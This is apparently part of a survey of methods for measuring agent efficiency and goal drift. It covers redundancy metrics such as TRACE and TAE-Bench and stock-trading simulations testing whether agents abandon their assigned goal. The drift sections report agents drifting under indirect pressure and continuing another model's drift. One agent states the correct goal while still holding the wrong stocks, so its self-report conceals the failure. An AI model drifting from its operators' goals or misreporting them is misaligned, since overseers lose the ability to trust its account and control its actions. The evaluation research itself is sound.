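Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *International Joint Testing Exercise*, report on tests by AI safety institutes and other public bodies from eight countries and the European Commission. In the cybersecurity part, two open models, Model E and Model F, had ten attempts at each puzzle to find a hidden string through code-breaking or hacking. A program flagged every run in which the agent called the same tool with identical arguments for three or more consecutive turns. It flagged 12.4% of Model F's runs and 28.9% of Model E's.

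Seah and colleagues interpret such a streak as a sign that the agent is stuck in a loop. Their example is an agent that sent the command "HEAD NORTH" to a program three times. If the program was a game in which each command moves the player one square, the agent was making progress. The rule ignores results, so it cannot distinguish that case from a real loop.

Some streaks may also have been sensible retries after faults in the test environment. On Intercode, the easier of the two sets of puzzles, a keyword search found signs of such faults in 40% of Model F's failed runs and 13% of Model E's. But Model E repeated itself more despite meeting fewer faults, so the faults probably do not explain the difference between the models.

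Run length might explain part of the difference. On failed puzzles from the harder set, Model E used up its token limit about 81% of the time, while Model F did so 19% of the time and tended to give up early. A longer run has more turns in which a streak could start. For example, if a model has an independent 2% chance of starting a streak in each block of ten turns, about 11% of its 60-turn runs and 29% of its 170-turn runs will contain at least one. Dividing the number of streaks by the number of turns would give a fairer comparison.

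The testers also compared the agents' written reasoning from one turn to the next and flagged runs where the similarity exceeded 0.75. They flagged 55.3% of Model E's runs and 3.6% of Model F's, a much wider gap than for actions. In their example, the agent wrote twice in the same words that it was giving up, and called the tool for doing so both times. The three-in-a-row rule would not flag this, because there were only two identical calls. The harness may also have been at fault, since the agent wrote that the system was not responding to its calls.

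### One run, six scores

| Score | Airline run | Better if | Calls it singles out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference length over run length | 5/10 = 50% | Higher | None |
| Run length over reference length | 10/5 = 2.0 | Lower | None |
| Same tool, arguments and result | 1/10 = 10% | Lower | 4 |
| Same tool and arguments | 2/10 = 20% | Lower | 4, 7 |
| Similar pairs | 2/45 = 4.4% | Lower | 2 with 4, 6 with 7 |
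| Three identical calls in a row | Not flagged | Not flagged | None |

Two repetitions in a single run give a redundancy rate of 20% when divided by its ten calls, but 4.4% when divided by its 45 pairs of calls. If the two rates were reported for different agents, a reader could wrongly conclude that one wasted over four times as much as the other. The streak rule classifies each run as a yes or a no, so its percentages are shares of runs. AgentChangeBench has its own duplicate rule, so its unit and denominator also need checking before its figures are compared with these.

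An efficiency of 50% is consistent with a duplicate share of 10% because only one of the run's five surplus calls is an exact duplicate.

### Waste without repetition

The other four surplus calls, such as the flight searches, are typical of what duplicate counts miss. He and colleagues describe an agent that, when asked about airports in Zurich, also fetched a list of every airport code in the world. Another agent called railway tools for a question about flights. Of the 183 runs in which Ye and colleagues found redundancy, 67 contained no repeated calls, so even a perfect duplicate detector would have missed more than a third of them.

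More varied tool calls are not evidence of progress. When Seah and colleagues raised Model E's temperature, which controls how random its output is, from 0.55 to 1.15, the number of distinct tool calls rose by about 142% while the average score fell by about 39%. A count of distinct calls alone would therefore have made the worse-scoring setting look more inventive.

Reworded searches are harder to classify. An agent that searches for "refund rules" and then for "cancellation refund policy" may get the same page twice, and matching on words would probably miss the repetition. *Utility-Guided Agent Orchestration for Efficient LLM Tool Use* (2026) compares an agent that avoids exact repeats with one that also avoids repeats in meaning. Matching on meaning cut the average number of calls from 1.56 to 1.40 and barely changed answer quality (F1 of 0.237 against 0.236). It also increased running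 time by 18%, because comparing meanings takes time. These runs were very short and the answers were poor in both versions, so the result may not hold for an agent that makes hundreds of calls.

Alternating loops, in which an agent switches between two calls in the pattern A, B, A, B, are easier to catch. *ProcCtrlBench* includes a separate category for them. The three-in-a-row rule never flags these loops, but a count of exact duplicates flags every call after the first two if each call keeps returning the same result.

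### When a cheap rule is enough

A live alarm is the best use for these rules. While an agent is running, nobody has a reference solution for the customer's request, and asking a judge model about every call would add cost and delay. A harness can compare each call with the previous two using very little computation. If all three match, it can notify a person or tell the agent that it is repeating itself. A false alarm then does little harm, and the developer can exempt tools meant for polling. Seah and colleagues likewise recommend that the software around an agent prevent it from looping when it gets stuck. Automatically stopping the run is riskier, since the third attempt after an outage may succeed.

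The repeated-call alarm needs to be paired with a step limit, because an agent can waste hundreds of calls without repeating one. Yu and colleagues cap each task at 30 steps, while their longest reference solution has 17. A cap also stops reworded searches and alternating loops, but only after the agent has used every allowed step.

Simple rules also work for comparing two versions of an agent on the same tasks with the same tools. If the duplicate share jumps from 3% to 12% after an update, something has probably changed, and a developer can read the flagged calls to find out what. A fall is harder to interpret, because the new version may have stopped repeating its searches or may have started rewording them.

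## Scoring each call by the information it adds

A duplicate count misses the flight searches in the airline run, even though their results contributed nothing to the cancellation or the refund. Several recent methods score each call by what it contributes. The agent can collect its facts with any tool and in any order, so these methods don't penalize an unexpected but valid route. In some methods, a language model decides what counts as a contribution after reading the run, while in others people decide beforehand by working through the task themselves.

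### TRACE and its evidence bank

Kim and colleagues built TRACE, in which an LLM judge scores a run without a reference solution. While the agent works, a program records each step as a piece of evidence, $e_t = (a_t, i_t, o_t)$: the tool, the input and the result. It leaves out the agent's written thoughts. The evidence collected so far forms the evidence bank, $\mathcal{E}_t = \{e_1, \dots, e_t\}$. Once the agent has given a correct answer, the judge reads that answer alongside the full bank and picks the smallest subset from which the answer follows, $\mathcal{E}_{\min}$. The efficiency of the run is

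$$\text{Eff}(T) = \frac{|\mathcal{E}_{\min}|}{|\mathcal{E}_n|}.$$

Choosing a whole subset at once avoids the deletion test's double counting. In the airline run, for example, a minimal subset keeps at most one of calls 2 and 4.

The formula suits tasks that ask a question better than tasks that require an action. In its final message, the airline agent reports that it has cancelled and refunded booking A. Strictly, only the results of calls 7 and 10 are needed to support that statement, so the efficiency is 2/10, or 20%. A judge that also counts the calls that gave the agent the information it needed to make those two would add calls 1, 2 and 5, raising the efficiency to 50%.

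TRACE also doesn't check whether an agent could have used fewer calls. An agent that adds up a column of figures in ten calls when one would have been enough still scores 100% if its answer depends on all ten. Kim and colleagues accept this because finding the shortest sequence of calls without a reference becomes intractable as the number of tools grows.

The test of the method used reference runs from two collections of tool-use tasks, GTA and m&m's, with the steps rearranged into other valid orders and unnecessary steps inserted for the judges to find. On GTA, accuracy is the share of steps a judge labels correctly. On m&m's, a judge gets a run right if it flags the right number of steps as unnecessary, even if they are the wrong steps. The table gives each judge's accuracy, in percent, when it reads the run as it stands and when it uses an evidence bank.

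| Judge | GTA, plain run | GTA, evidence bank | m&m's, plain run | m&m's, evidence bank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86.1 | 94.6 | 86.1 | 85.8 |
| GPT-4.1 | 81.5 | 94.2 | 84.4 | 86.1 |
| o3-mini | 90.2 | 94.1 | 88.1 | 88.6 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 76.6 | 90.0 | 86.5 | 87.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 55.7 | 70.5 | 44.6 | 64.1 |

The bank helped every judge on GTA but made little difference on m&m's except to the smallest model, perhaps because m&m's runs contain no written thoughts and so have less clutter to remove. The accuracies look far better than judges' scores on RedundancyBench, but steps inserted into a clean run are probably easier to find.

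The judges agreed less about runs that agents produced themselves. For the successful runs of a Llama-3.1-8B agent, average efficiency was 46% with o3-mini as the judge and 74% with GPT-4.1. Judges can still agree on which of two agents is more efficient. Qwen-7B and Llama-3.3-70B had similar answer scores, 39% and 37%, but their efficiencies averaged 90% and 78%. All four judges rated Qwen-7B as more efficient, although the gap was only one point with Claude Sonnet 4.

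### Judge prompts for individual calls

An evaluator can also ask a judge about the calls directly, but the result then depends heavily on the prompt's wording. *ASTRA* (2026), a paper on training tool-using agents, includes a prompt that tells the judge to score each call 0 or 1. A call scores 1 if the user's goal would be impossible or very hard to reach without it, and 0 if it fetches information the agent already has, uses made-up arguments, or splits up work that the tool could have done in one batch. The run's conciseness score is the average over all calls.

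The prompt sensibly allows a second read of the same record if the agent needs a fresh copy, and a retry after a timeout or network fault but not after a clear error. In the airline run, a judge following these rules would accept call 7 as a retry. It would probably accept call 6 as well, since the agent chose the right action with the right arguments and the network failed. Calls 3, 4, 8 and 9 would earn 0, for a score of 6/10. *ASTRA* records failed calls in a separate score, so a developer can distinguish bad decisions from network failures. But the training pipeline averages conciseness with six other scores, so even a run in which every call was redundant loses only a seventh of the maximum.

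*ET-Agent* (Chen, Dong and Dou, 2026) uses a coarser prompt. The judge receives the question, the correct answer and the run, and decides whether the run contains any redundant or ineffective call. A call is redundant if its result repeats earlier content, goes unused in later reasoning, or does not contribute to the final answer. It is ineffective if its result is irrelevant or unhelpful. The judge gives a single yes or no for the whole run, so the airline run gets the same verdict as a run with one duplicate call.

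Chen and colleagues define conciseness as the share of runs with no redundant call, so it depends on run length, as do other yes-or-no verdicts on whole runs. Their measure also counts runs that reached a wrong answer. An agent called IKEA solved only 10% of one set of mathematics problems, but the judge found no redundant call in 33% of its runs.

A judge that sees the correct answer can easily recognise dead ends, but it can also easily penalise a search that was reasonable at the time. *ET-Agent* uses a separate prompt to identify the earliest redundant step and propose a simpler replacement. This is more useful to a developer than a yes-or-no verdict, but it leaves any later redundant steps unmarked.

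### How TAE-Bench builds an evidence graph

*Beyond Task Success* describes TAE-Bench, a benchmark from November 2026 that replaces the judge's opinion with a list of facts people drew up in advance. It has 191 tasks involving documents, spreadsheets, images, audio and code. In the 148 routine tasks, the agent applies stated rules, such as checking receipts against a reimbursement policy. In the 43 strategy tasks, it has to work out something unstated, such as which holiday calendar explains the hours recorded in a spreadsheet. Every model runs in the same harness with the same 27 tools.

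Three experts solve each task separately. The team then pools the facts they relied on, traces each to its source, merges duplicates, and works backwards from the required output to fill any gaps. Each fact, intermediate result or required state becomes a node in the task's evidence graph, and an edge connects one node to another that it supports. In one audit, the contents of receipt C04 and the policy's rule on alcohol both support classifying claim C04 as alcohol. The graphs contain 11,846 nodes in all, or about 62 per task.

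Every node has a check that a program can run on the record of a call. The check for receipt C04 passes if the agent extracted the relevant text or looked at the original image. It should fail if the agent found the same amount on a different receipt. The edges don't prescribe an order, and an agent doesn't have to reach every node, because some nodes belong to alternative solutions.

After the run, the program goes through the calls in sequence, leaving out the final submission:

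1. A call that failed gets the label Error.
2. A call with the same tool and arguments as an earlier successful call gets the label Repeat.
3. For any other call, the program runs the checks of all nodes that no earlier call has matched. If at least one passes, the call is Effective.
4. The program then traces how the agent used files, folders and names that it had created or discovered. A call that prepared the way for an Effective call also becomes Effective.
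5. The remaining calls are Redundant.

Step 4 matters for agents that write code. An agent may write a script in one call, run it in another, and read the output in a third. Only the last call reveals a fact from the graph, but all three receive credit. A call that writes a script the agent never uses receives none.

If a run has $T$ calls and $U$ of them are Effective, its score is $U/T$. A model's effective interaction rate is the average of this score over the tasks it solved:

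$$\text{EIR}(m) = \frac{1}{|S_m|}\sum_{\tau \in S_m}\frac{U_{m\tau}}{T_{m\tau}}.$$

Here $S_m$ is the set of model $m$'s successful runs that have at least one call and are fully labeled. On one task that both models solved, GPT-6.1 Sol had two Effective steps out of three, and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash had two out of fifteen.

### The airline run again

Suppose the graph for the airline task has five nodes: the customer's bookings, the details of A, the refund rule, the cancelled status of A, and the recorded refund.

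| Call | New evidence | Label |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Look up the user | The customer's bookings | Effective |
| 2. Look up A | Details of A | Effective |
| 3. Look up B | None in the graph | Redundant |
| 4. Look up A again | Not checked, same call as 2 | Repeat |
| 5. Read the policy | The refund rule | Effective |
| 6. Cancel A (network error) | Not checked, call failed | Error |
| 7. Cancel A | A is cancelled | Effective |
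| 8. Search flights | None in the graph | Redundant |
| 9. Search cheaper flights | None in the graph | Redundant |
| 10. Refund A | The refund is recorded | Effective |

The rate is 5/10, or 50%. Call 7 escapes the Repeat label because the program compares calls only with earlier successful ones.

Comparing the run's length with the reference solution also gave 50%. If the agent skips the policy check, that score improves, whereas the effective interaction rate falls to 4/9, or 44%. However, the effective interaction rate does not always penalize skipping the check. An agent that made only calls 1, 2, 7 and 10 would score 100% without reading the policy, because the denominator counts the calls it made, not the evidence it should have collected.

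The rate can also favour an agent that splits its work into small pieces. In an audit of 32 receipts, GPT-6.1 Sol combined the images into four sheets and finished in 14 calls. GPT-6.1 Terra read the receipts one by one and took 50 calls. Suppose ten calls in each run were useless and the rest Effective. Sol would score 4/14, or 29%, and Terra 40/50, or 80%, for the same answer and the same number of useless calls. Evaluators should therefore report the number of calls next to the rate, as *Beyond Task Success* does.

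### What an evidence graph misses

Only the first call that obtains a fact gets direct credit. If an agent extracts the total from a blurred receipt and then enlarges the image to check it, the second call normally counts as Redundant. Yet *Beyond Task Success* itself mentions hard-to-read receipts as a case where extra calls are justified.

Like any duplicate count that ignores results, the Repeat rule can flag a call that returns something new, and here it can also leave new evidence uncredited. If a programming agent corrects a script and reruns it with the same command, the second run counts as a Repeat unless the first crashed. The program doesn't check Repeat calls against the graph, so the corrected output gets no credit when it first appears.

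Useful exploration can also go uncredited because no expert thought of it. Kimi-K3.1-Pro solved a geometry puzzle by building candidate shapes, projecting them back onto the picture and comparing the fit. It used 35 calls, of which 8 were scored Effective. Some of the other 27 may have been wasteful, but some may have been part of a good method that the three experts hadn't used. This would bias comparisons between models if some models' methods are closer to the experts' than others.

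A passed check shows that the evidence reached the agent, but not whether the agent used it. In a spreadsheet task, Qwen3.8-Max printed the one empty formula cell and then submitted the file unchanged. In three other failed runs, the agents had sound evidence but attached it to the wrong meaning, object or version. *ET-Agent* prompts its judge to assess whether later reasoning used a result, but the judge has to infer that from the text.

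*Beyond Task Success* proposes an audit to measure such errors. Two reviewers label complete runs without seeing the program's labels, and the program passes if it misses at most 10% of the calls the reviewers consider useful. The paper gives no results from this audit, so the size of the error is unknown. If 60% of calls were useful, and the program missed 10% of those but counted no useless calls as useful, the measured rate would be 54%.

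The benchmark cost about $12,000, or about $63 per task, including task design, annotation and evaluation. That is affordable for a fixed set of tasks, but a company cannot have three experts solve each customer's request before the agent starts on it.

### Results for 27 models

All 27 models had lower accuracy and lower effective interaction rates on strategy tasks than on routine ones. The table gives both measures and the average number of calls for six of the models.

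| Model | Strategy: accuracy | Rate | Calls | Routine: accuracy | Rate | Calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 65.1% | 52.4% | 26.2 | 93.2% | 81.8% | 14.7 |
| Kimi-K3.1-Pro | 65.1% | 33.9% | 62.4 | 90.5% | 50.7% | 32.9 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 60.5% | 46.2% | 34.2 | 87.8% | 75.6% | 17.8 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 51.2% | 60.6% | 23.9 | 93.2% | 79.9% | 14.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 41.9% | 54.6% | 22.6 | 66.9% | 74.1% | 15.7 |
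| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 41.9% | 22.3% | 92.7 | 81.1% | 37.1% | 50.8 |

GPT-6 Astra and Kimi-K3.1-Pro each solved 28 of the 43 strategy tasks, so they tie on outcomes. Kimi made more than twice as many calls on average, and a smaller share of the calls in its successful runs produced or prepared evidence. Multiplying that share by the average number of calls would not give the number of useful calls, because the share covers only successful runs and the average also includes failed ones. The two models also may not have solved the same 28 tasks.

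### Comparing models on tasks both solved

Each model's rate is an average over the tasks that model solved, which can make a better model look worse. For example, two models might both have a rate of 80% on the easy tasks they solve and 50% on the hard ones. If one solves ten easy tasks, it averages 80%, while if the other solves the same ten and also ten hard ones, it averages 65%. Something like this may have happened with the Claude models on strategy tasks, where Sonnet 5.5 had a higher rate than Opus 5.5 but solved far fewer tasks.

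The remedy is to compare two models only on tasks that both solved. *Beyond Task Success* does this for six pairs from the same model families. In the table, a negative difference in calls means the first model made fewer.

| Pair | Tasks both solved | Calls | Difference in calls (95% interval) | Difference in rate, points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra / GPT-6.1 Terra | 158 | 15.16 / 18.92 | −3.77 (−4.78 to −2.83) | +8.15 |
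| MiMo-V2.6-Pro / Flash | 102 | 28.53 / 33.13 | −4.60 (−6.78 to −2.71) | +4.92 |
| Kimi-K3.1-Pro / Kimi-K3 | 127 | 26.96 / 29.73 | −2.77 (−5.32 to −0.04) | −2.56 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 / Haiku 5.5 | 95 | 14.43 / 21.63 | −7.20 (−9.00 to −5.49) | +10.68 |
| Qwen4-Max / Qwen3.8-Max | 127 | 26.57 / 26.83 | −0.26 (−2.37 to 2.09) | +4.02 |
| Gemini-4-Argon / Gemini-3.8-Flash | 105 | 16.43 / 35.95 | −19.52 (−22.30 to −16.89) | +28.91 |

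The intervals come from bootstrapping, which repeatedly draws a random sample of the shared tasks, with replacement, and recomputes the difference. For the Qwen pair, the interval includes zero, so the data do not show that either model needs fewer calls. The Kimi interval barely excludes zero. The differences in rate have no intervals, so small ones, such as Kimi's 2.56 points, are hard to interpret.

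For two pairs of models, *Beyond Task Success* also breaks down the difference in call counts by type of call. MiMo-V2.6-Pro made 4.60 fewer calls than Flash. Redundant calls accounted for 82% of that difference, and Repeat and Error calls for only 8%. Between Qwen3.8-Max and Tencent's Hunyuan hy4, the figures were 84% and 1%. A duplicate counter would therefore have detected almost none of either difference.

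Comparing two models only on tasks that both solve tends to favor easier tasks. Of the 127 tasks that both Kimi models solved, 114 are routine. Only 18 tasks were solved by all 27 models, so the comparisons are made in pairs.

### What successful runs leave out

TRACE and TAE-Bench restrict their headline efficiency scores to successful runs. This is reasonable, because otherwise an agent that gave up after one useful call would look perfectly efficient. But every model on TAE-Bench averaged more calls in failed runs than in successful ones, so the score omits the runs that tend to be longer.

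Comparing the two Kimi models only on tasks that both solved would hide most of the difference between them. On those tasks, the newer model saved fewer than three calls. On the 25 tasks that both failed, it averaged 74 calls, while the older model averaged 114. The older model also needed almost twice as many rounds (queries to the model) on the 16 tasks where both submitted a wrong answer, so running into limits more often does not fully explain the gap.

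Evidence graphs can help score calls in failed runs, since a call can find a relevant fact even if the agent later fails. On the geometry puzzle that Kimi-K3.1-Pro solved, Kimi-K3 failed after 64 calls, 5 of which were Effective. A separate rate for failed runs would let evaluators see such cases without rewarding agents for giving up early.

### Counting turns separately from calls

A customer may never notice an extra database lookup, but will notice being asked the same question three times. Han, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *RideWay*, therefore score the two separately. Their benchmark has 58 tasks in Chinese in which an agent books rides for a simulated customer. To set a reference for each task, people took the agent's place, talked to the same simulated customer and used the same tools. The medians of their tool calls and of their messages to the customer became the task's floors,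 $f_{\text{tool}}$ and $f_{\text{turn}}$. An agent's excess is whatever it uses beyond them:

$$e_{\text{tool}} = \max(0,\, c_{\text{tool}} - f_{\text{tool}}), \qquad e_{\text{turn}} = \max(0,\, c_{\text{turn}} - f_{\text{turn}}).$$

A failed run scores 0. A successful one scores

$$U = \lambda_{\text{tool}}^{\,e_{\text{tool}}} \cdot \lambda_{\text{turn}}^{\,e_{\text{turn}}}.$$

Han and colleagues fitted the two penalties to 320 human judgements. For each judgement, a person read two successful runs of the same task and chose the more efficient one or declared a tie. The best fit was $\lambda_{\text{tool}} = 0.884$ and $\lambda_{\text{turn}} = 0.783$, so each extra call lowers the score by about 12% and each extra turn by about 22%. On the logarithmic scale of the fit, the penalty for a turn is 2.01 times the penalty for a call (90% interval 1.40 to 2.96).

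Three of their successful runs have very different kinds of excess. The scores in the last column follow from the formula.

| Task and model | Excess calls | Excess turns | What happened | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ride to a McDonald's, Ministral 3B | 18 | 0 | Searched for five wrong places before using the destination it had been given, and retried bookings | 0.11 |
| Airport pickup, Kimi K2.6 | 1 | 7 | Asked for the same address three times after the customer had twice told it to handle the matter | 0.16 |
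| Errands and airport, Qwen 3.7 Max | 4 | 6 | Asked again for a flight number after being told to decide, then cancelled and rebooked the first leg | 0.14 |

If the five-call reference solution were the minimum for the airline run, and the agent sent no unnecessary messages, the run would have five excess calls and score 0.54. But the penalties are based on judgements about Chinese ride-hailing and might differ for airline customers.

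Han and colleagues then tested the score on tasks they had not used for fitting. In 75 comparisons where the person preferred one run, the score matched that preference 78.7% of the time. It matched in 90.6% of cases where the runs differed in number of turns, but in only 58.3% of the 12 cases where that difference was three turns or fewer. When the runs differed only in tool calls, it matched in 11 of 22 cases, no better than chance.

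Two annotators who independently judged 23 call-only pairs agreed on 78.3% of them, so they were probably responding to what the calls did rather than choosing at random. In all 11 pairs where the person preferred the run with more calls, Han and colleagues found that the extra calls were mainly useful checks. In one pair, an agent planning a sightseeing tour made 28 calls, compared with 20 in the other run, and used 18 of the 28 to check travel times between stops before committing to a route.

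## Measuring goal drift in controlled simulations

The airline agent's flight searches did not show whether its goal had changed, and counting useful calls cannot show this either. Researchers avoid this problem by building simulations in which two goals require different actions. If every available stock is either clean or profitable, but not both, each purchase shows which goal the agent is pursuing, and researchers can measure drift by how the agent spends its money.

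### The stock-trading test

Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, the conference version of their technical report, put an agent in charge of a portfolio at a fictional firm called Apex Capital. The system prompt sets a goal, such as minimising the portfolio companies' emissions. Each simulated quarter, the agent receives a budget, some news and a list of stocks with growth forecasts, and it has tools for checking emissions, buying and selling. In one sample quarter, the high-emission stocks had growth forecasts of 8% to 11% and the low-emission ones less than 2%, so the agent could not buy a stock with both low emissions and high forecast growth.

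The pressure towards the competing goal is indirect, and nobody tells the agent to change its goal. A pension fund complains about its returns, and news articles describe rival funds that did better after dropping their environmental rules. Colleagues send unrelated technical questions. Once the agent starts buying the wrong stocks, news articles praise the fund's new direction. The messages also leave out the argument that higher profits would help the environment, because an agent that believed this could buy polluting stocks without having changed its goal. Arike and colleagues found that messages worked better when they presented drifting as a way to help someone, such as pensioners, than when they bluntly demanded it.

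In a second set-up, the agent is prompted to maximise profit until the firm manages $5 billion, then switch at once to minimising emissions and sell its polluting stocks. Nobody announces the switch, so the agent has to check the total itself. The switch is due after a preset number of steps, between 2 and 64. This imitates intrinsification on a small scale, since the agent may keep pursuing profit after it has served its purpose as a means.

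### Drift through action and through inaction

The first score compares the agent's purchases with those in a baseline run, in which it starts with no stocks and faces no pressure. Let $A$ be the total invested in stocks that fit the system goal, and $M$ the total available to invest, including the proceeds of sales. The subscript $e$ marks the run under evaluation, counted from the end of any temporary phase, and $b$ the baseline. Then

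$$GD_{\text{actions}} = \max\left(0,\ \frac{A_b}{M_b} - \frac{A_e}{M_e}\right).$$

(The paper's own formula adds up cumulative investments step by step, which would count early purchases repeatedly. Its worked example uses plain shares of the budget, as here.)

The second score applies only after a temporary goal. Let $\beta$ be the value of the stocks left over from that goal and $\Omega$ the value of the whole portfolio, both at the final step $t_N$:

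$$\psi_e = \frac{\beta_e(t_N)}{\Omega_e(t_N)}, \qquad \psi_b = \frac{\beta_b(t_N)}{\Omega_b(t_N)}, \qquad GD_{\text{inaction}} = \max(0,\ \psi_e - \psi_b).$$

Suppose an agent switches back to the emissions goal and puts all its new money into clean stocks, but never sells its polluting ones, which still make up 70% of its portfolio at the end. If the baseline agent holds no polluting stocks, the agent scores 0 for drift through action and 0.7 for drift through inaction.

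Arike and colleagues ran each configuration with 20 random seeds, which determine the stocks, prices and messages. For each run, they subtracted the baseline and set any negative result to zero, and then they averaged the results, so chance variation can only push the average up. An agent that lands five points above its baseline in half the runs and five points below in the other half scores 0.025, even though it has not drifted overall. In the temporary-goal tests, all 20 runs of a model continue from a single recorded first phase, so they do not show how much the result would vary with a different history.

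### What the older models did

The tests covered Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. These are earlier-generation models from 2024, so their scores are now useful mainly as evidence about what causes drift.

The researchers compared two system prompts under 30 steps of pressure. The weak prompt only stated the goal. The strong prompt also called it the agent's "one and only goal" and told the agent to spend its whole budget on it and ignore the other consideration. With the weak prompt, drift through action ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 when the goal was profit and from 0.25 to 0.37 when the goal was low emissions. The strong prompt significantly reduced drift for every model and both goals, leaving little drift. The two more capable models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, had drift scores above 0.9 with the weak profit prompt and showed the larger relative improvement with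 the strong one.

These figures probably overstate the effect of the pressure. According to the technical report, every baseline run used the strong prompt, so a weak-prompt score reflects both the pressure and the weaker wording. A fund manager told only to maximise profit might reasonably give some weight to clients' concerns about groundwater. An agent that did the same would score as drifting, even if it would have made the same choices without the emails.

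The temporary goal was harder to handle, even with a strong prompt. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after a 16-step first phase without added pressure, and all the models except Claude 3.5 Sonnet drifted considerably as the phase grew longer. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had an action score of zero in all 240 runs. Its one notable failure was an inaction score of 0.72 after 64 steps (about 86,000 tokens) with added pressure. Inaction scores were consistently higher than action scores across the models.

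At the end of each run, the researchers also asked the agent to state its goal, and a judge model classified the answer. The answers mostly matched the drift scores. But Claude 3.5 Sonnet never stated a drifted goal, even in the configuration where it kept many of the wrong stocks, so asking for its goal would not have revealed that failure.

### Is the history to blame?

A longer first phase changes several things at once. It puts more text between the instructions and the current decision, fills the record with examples of profit-seeking, and leaves the agent with a larger portfolio to sort out. Arike and colleagues tried to separate these with four variations, the first three of which left out the 64-step phase:

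- They replaced the first phase with one repeated token, matched for length. Drift fell well below its original level for every model, apart from Claude 3.5 Haiku's inaction score.
- They kept the user's messages but replaced the agent's replies and tool calls with a meaningless sentence. Drift rose with the number of such replies.
- They had GPT-4o mini continue first phases recorded from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and the reverse. GPT-4o mini drifted less than after its own first phases. Claude 3.5 Sonnet began buying the wrong stocks, which it had never done after its own.
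- They emptied the context before the switch, keeping only the system prompt and the portfolio. Drift no longer increased with the length of the first phase.

The researchers conclude that the main cause of goal drift is pattern-matching, in which the model continues the kind of behaviour already in its context. This would also explain why agents that faced pressure but had no temporary goal did so well with a strong prompt. They could stay on target by repeating their earlier choices, whereas agents given a temporary goal had to break with theirs.

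The second variation is weaker support for this than it looks. An agent that copies the meaningless sentence makes no tool calls and so receives the maximum drift score, even though it isn't pursuing profit or any other goal. The correlations between these scores and the original ones ranged from 0.16 to 0.89, but each is based on five data points, and Arike and colleagues call the result only suggestive. Most of the differences in the third variation were not statistically significant.

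In the first and last variations, a long context without examples and a large portfolio without a history each produced little drift. Together, these results make the content of the history the most likely cause. The survey *The Horizon Gap* reports a compatible result from Vending-Bench, a simulated vending-machine business, where failures showed no clear link to the context window filling up. However, emptying the context is risky in practice because compaction may remove an instruction along with the bad examples.

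### Newer models, and drift they inherit

In *Inherited Goal Drift* (March 2026), Menon, Saebo and colleagues repeated the trading test with GPT-5.1, GPT-5-mini, Qwen3-235B, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5. They ran the last two with and without "thinking", in which the model reasons at length before it acts. The system goal was profit, and each experiment used ten seeds. After 30 steps of pressure, all five models showed no drift apart from small fluctuations. GPT-4o mini, included for comparison, still drifted.

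Part of this improvement may come from changes in the test. Menon and colleagues used a stronger prompt than Arike and colleagues' strong one, and left out the distracting questions from coworkers. The older models had also drifted little when they had a strong prompt and faced only pressure. GPT-4o mini still drifted, which suggests that the newer models are better, but the fair comparison is with the older models' small drift under the strong prompt, not the 0.93 under the weak one.

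The researchers then took one 30-step run in which GPT-4o mini had drifted and had each newer model continue it for ten steps, with the system prompt still naming profit as the goal and the pressure continuing. Qwen3-235B and standard Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had kept to the goal in their own runs, generally made the drift worse. The thinking versions of Gemini and Claude usually identified the right goal but had trouble acting on it. Only the two GPT-5 models reliably returned to the goal. Results for most models varied a lot from run to run. All the models continued the same recording, so a different drifted run might produce a different ranking.

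The same thing could happen outside a simulation whenever a harness transfers a task from a cheap model to a stronger one. Even if the stronger model passed every drift test from a clean start, it may continue the first model's mistake.

Taking over after a temporary goal was harder still. GPT-4o mini first pursued low emissions for 16 or 32 steps, then had ten steps in which it should have returned to profit before a newer model took over. When the low-emissions phase lasted 16 steps, GPT-5.1 and the thinking version of Gemini consistently reached zero drift within ten steps. Only GPT-5.1 did so when the phase lasted 32 steps. Most of the others recognised that the goal was now profit and spent their new budgets accordingly, but did not sell the old stocks. In one transcript, Qwen3-235B called two holdings prime candidates for sale but kept them because it had "no explicit sell orders".

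It is debatable whether this is goal drift. The agent is disobeying an instruction, since the prompt requires it to use its entire budget, including earlier investments. But it names the right goal, and its purchases serve that goal. *The LLM Proposes, the Executive Disposes* (2026) similarly criticizes aggregate drift scores for not showing which failure occurred. It distinguishes cases in which the goal has disappeared from the agent's later contexts from cases in which the goal is present but the agent no longer connects it to the object it concerns. An agent that names the right goal but keeps the wrong stocks doesn't fit the first description, and reminding it of the goal would probably not help much.

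### One portfolio, two scores

Menon and colleagues replaced the original formulas with a single score for each time step:

$$GD_t = 0.5 - 0.5\left(\frac{B_{\text{system}}^{(t)} - B_{\text{misaligned}}^{(t)}}{B_{\text{total}}^{(t)}}\right),$$

where the three quantities are the money in stocks that fit the system goal, the money in stocks that don't, and the total.

Suppose an agent has 60% of its money in the right stocks and 40% in the wrong ones, while an undisturbed baseline agent has 80% in the right ones. The original action score is $0.8 - 0.6 = 0.2$. The newer score is $0.5 - 0.5(0.6 - 0.4) = 0.4$. The newer score is twice as high because it measures the distance from perfect obedience instead of from the agent's usual behaviour, so it includes the 0.2 that the agent would have scored without any pressure.

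The scores also treat time differently. The original action score is cumulative and covers every purchase in the evaluation phase, while the newer one is state-based and depends on the agent's current holdings. In a hypothetical run with constant prices, the baseline agent always buys the right stocks. The tested agent receives $1 million a quarter for ten quarters, buys the wrong stocks for the first five, then sells them all and buys only the right ones. Counting the $5 million from sales, it has $15 million to invest and puts $10 million of that into the right stocks. Its cumulative score is $1 - 10/15$, or about 0.33, while its state-based score is 1 for the first five quarters and 0 from then on.

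The pattern reverses when an agent takes over an existing portfolio. If it inherits 30 quarters of wrong purchases and makes ten quarters of right ones without selling anything, 25% of the portfolio is now in the right stocks. The state-based score is 0.75, even though a cumulative score of the new agent's own purchases would be 0. Evaluators should use the state-based score to measure recovery, but they should report purchases separately to show whether the agent is still buying the wrong stocks or has only failed to sell the earlier ones.

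### Switching goals and ranking instructions

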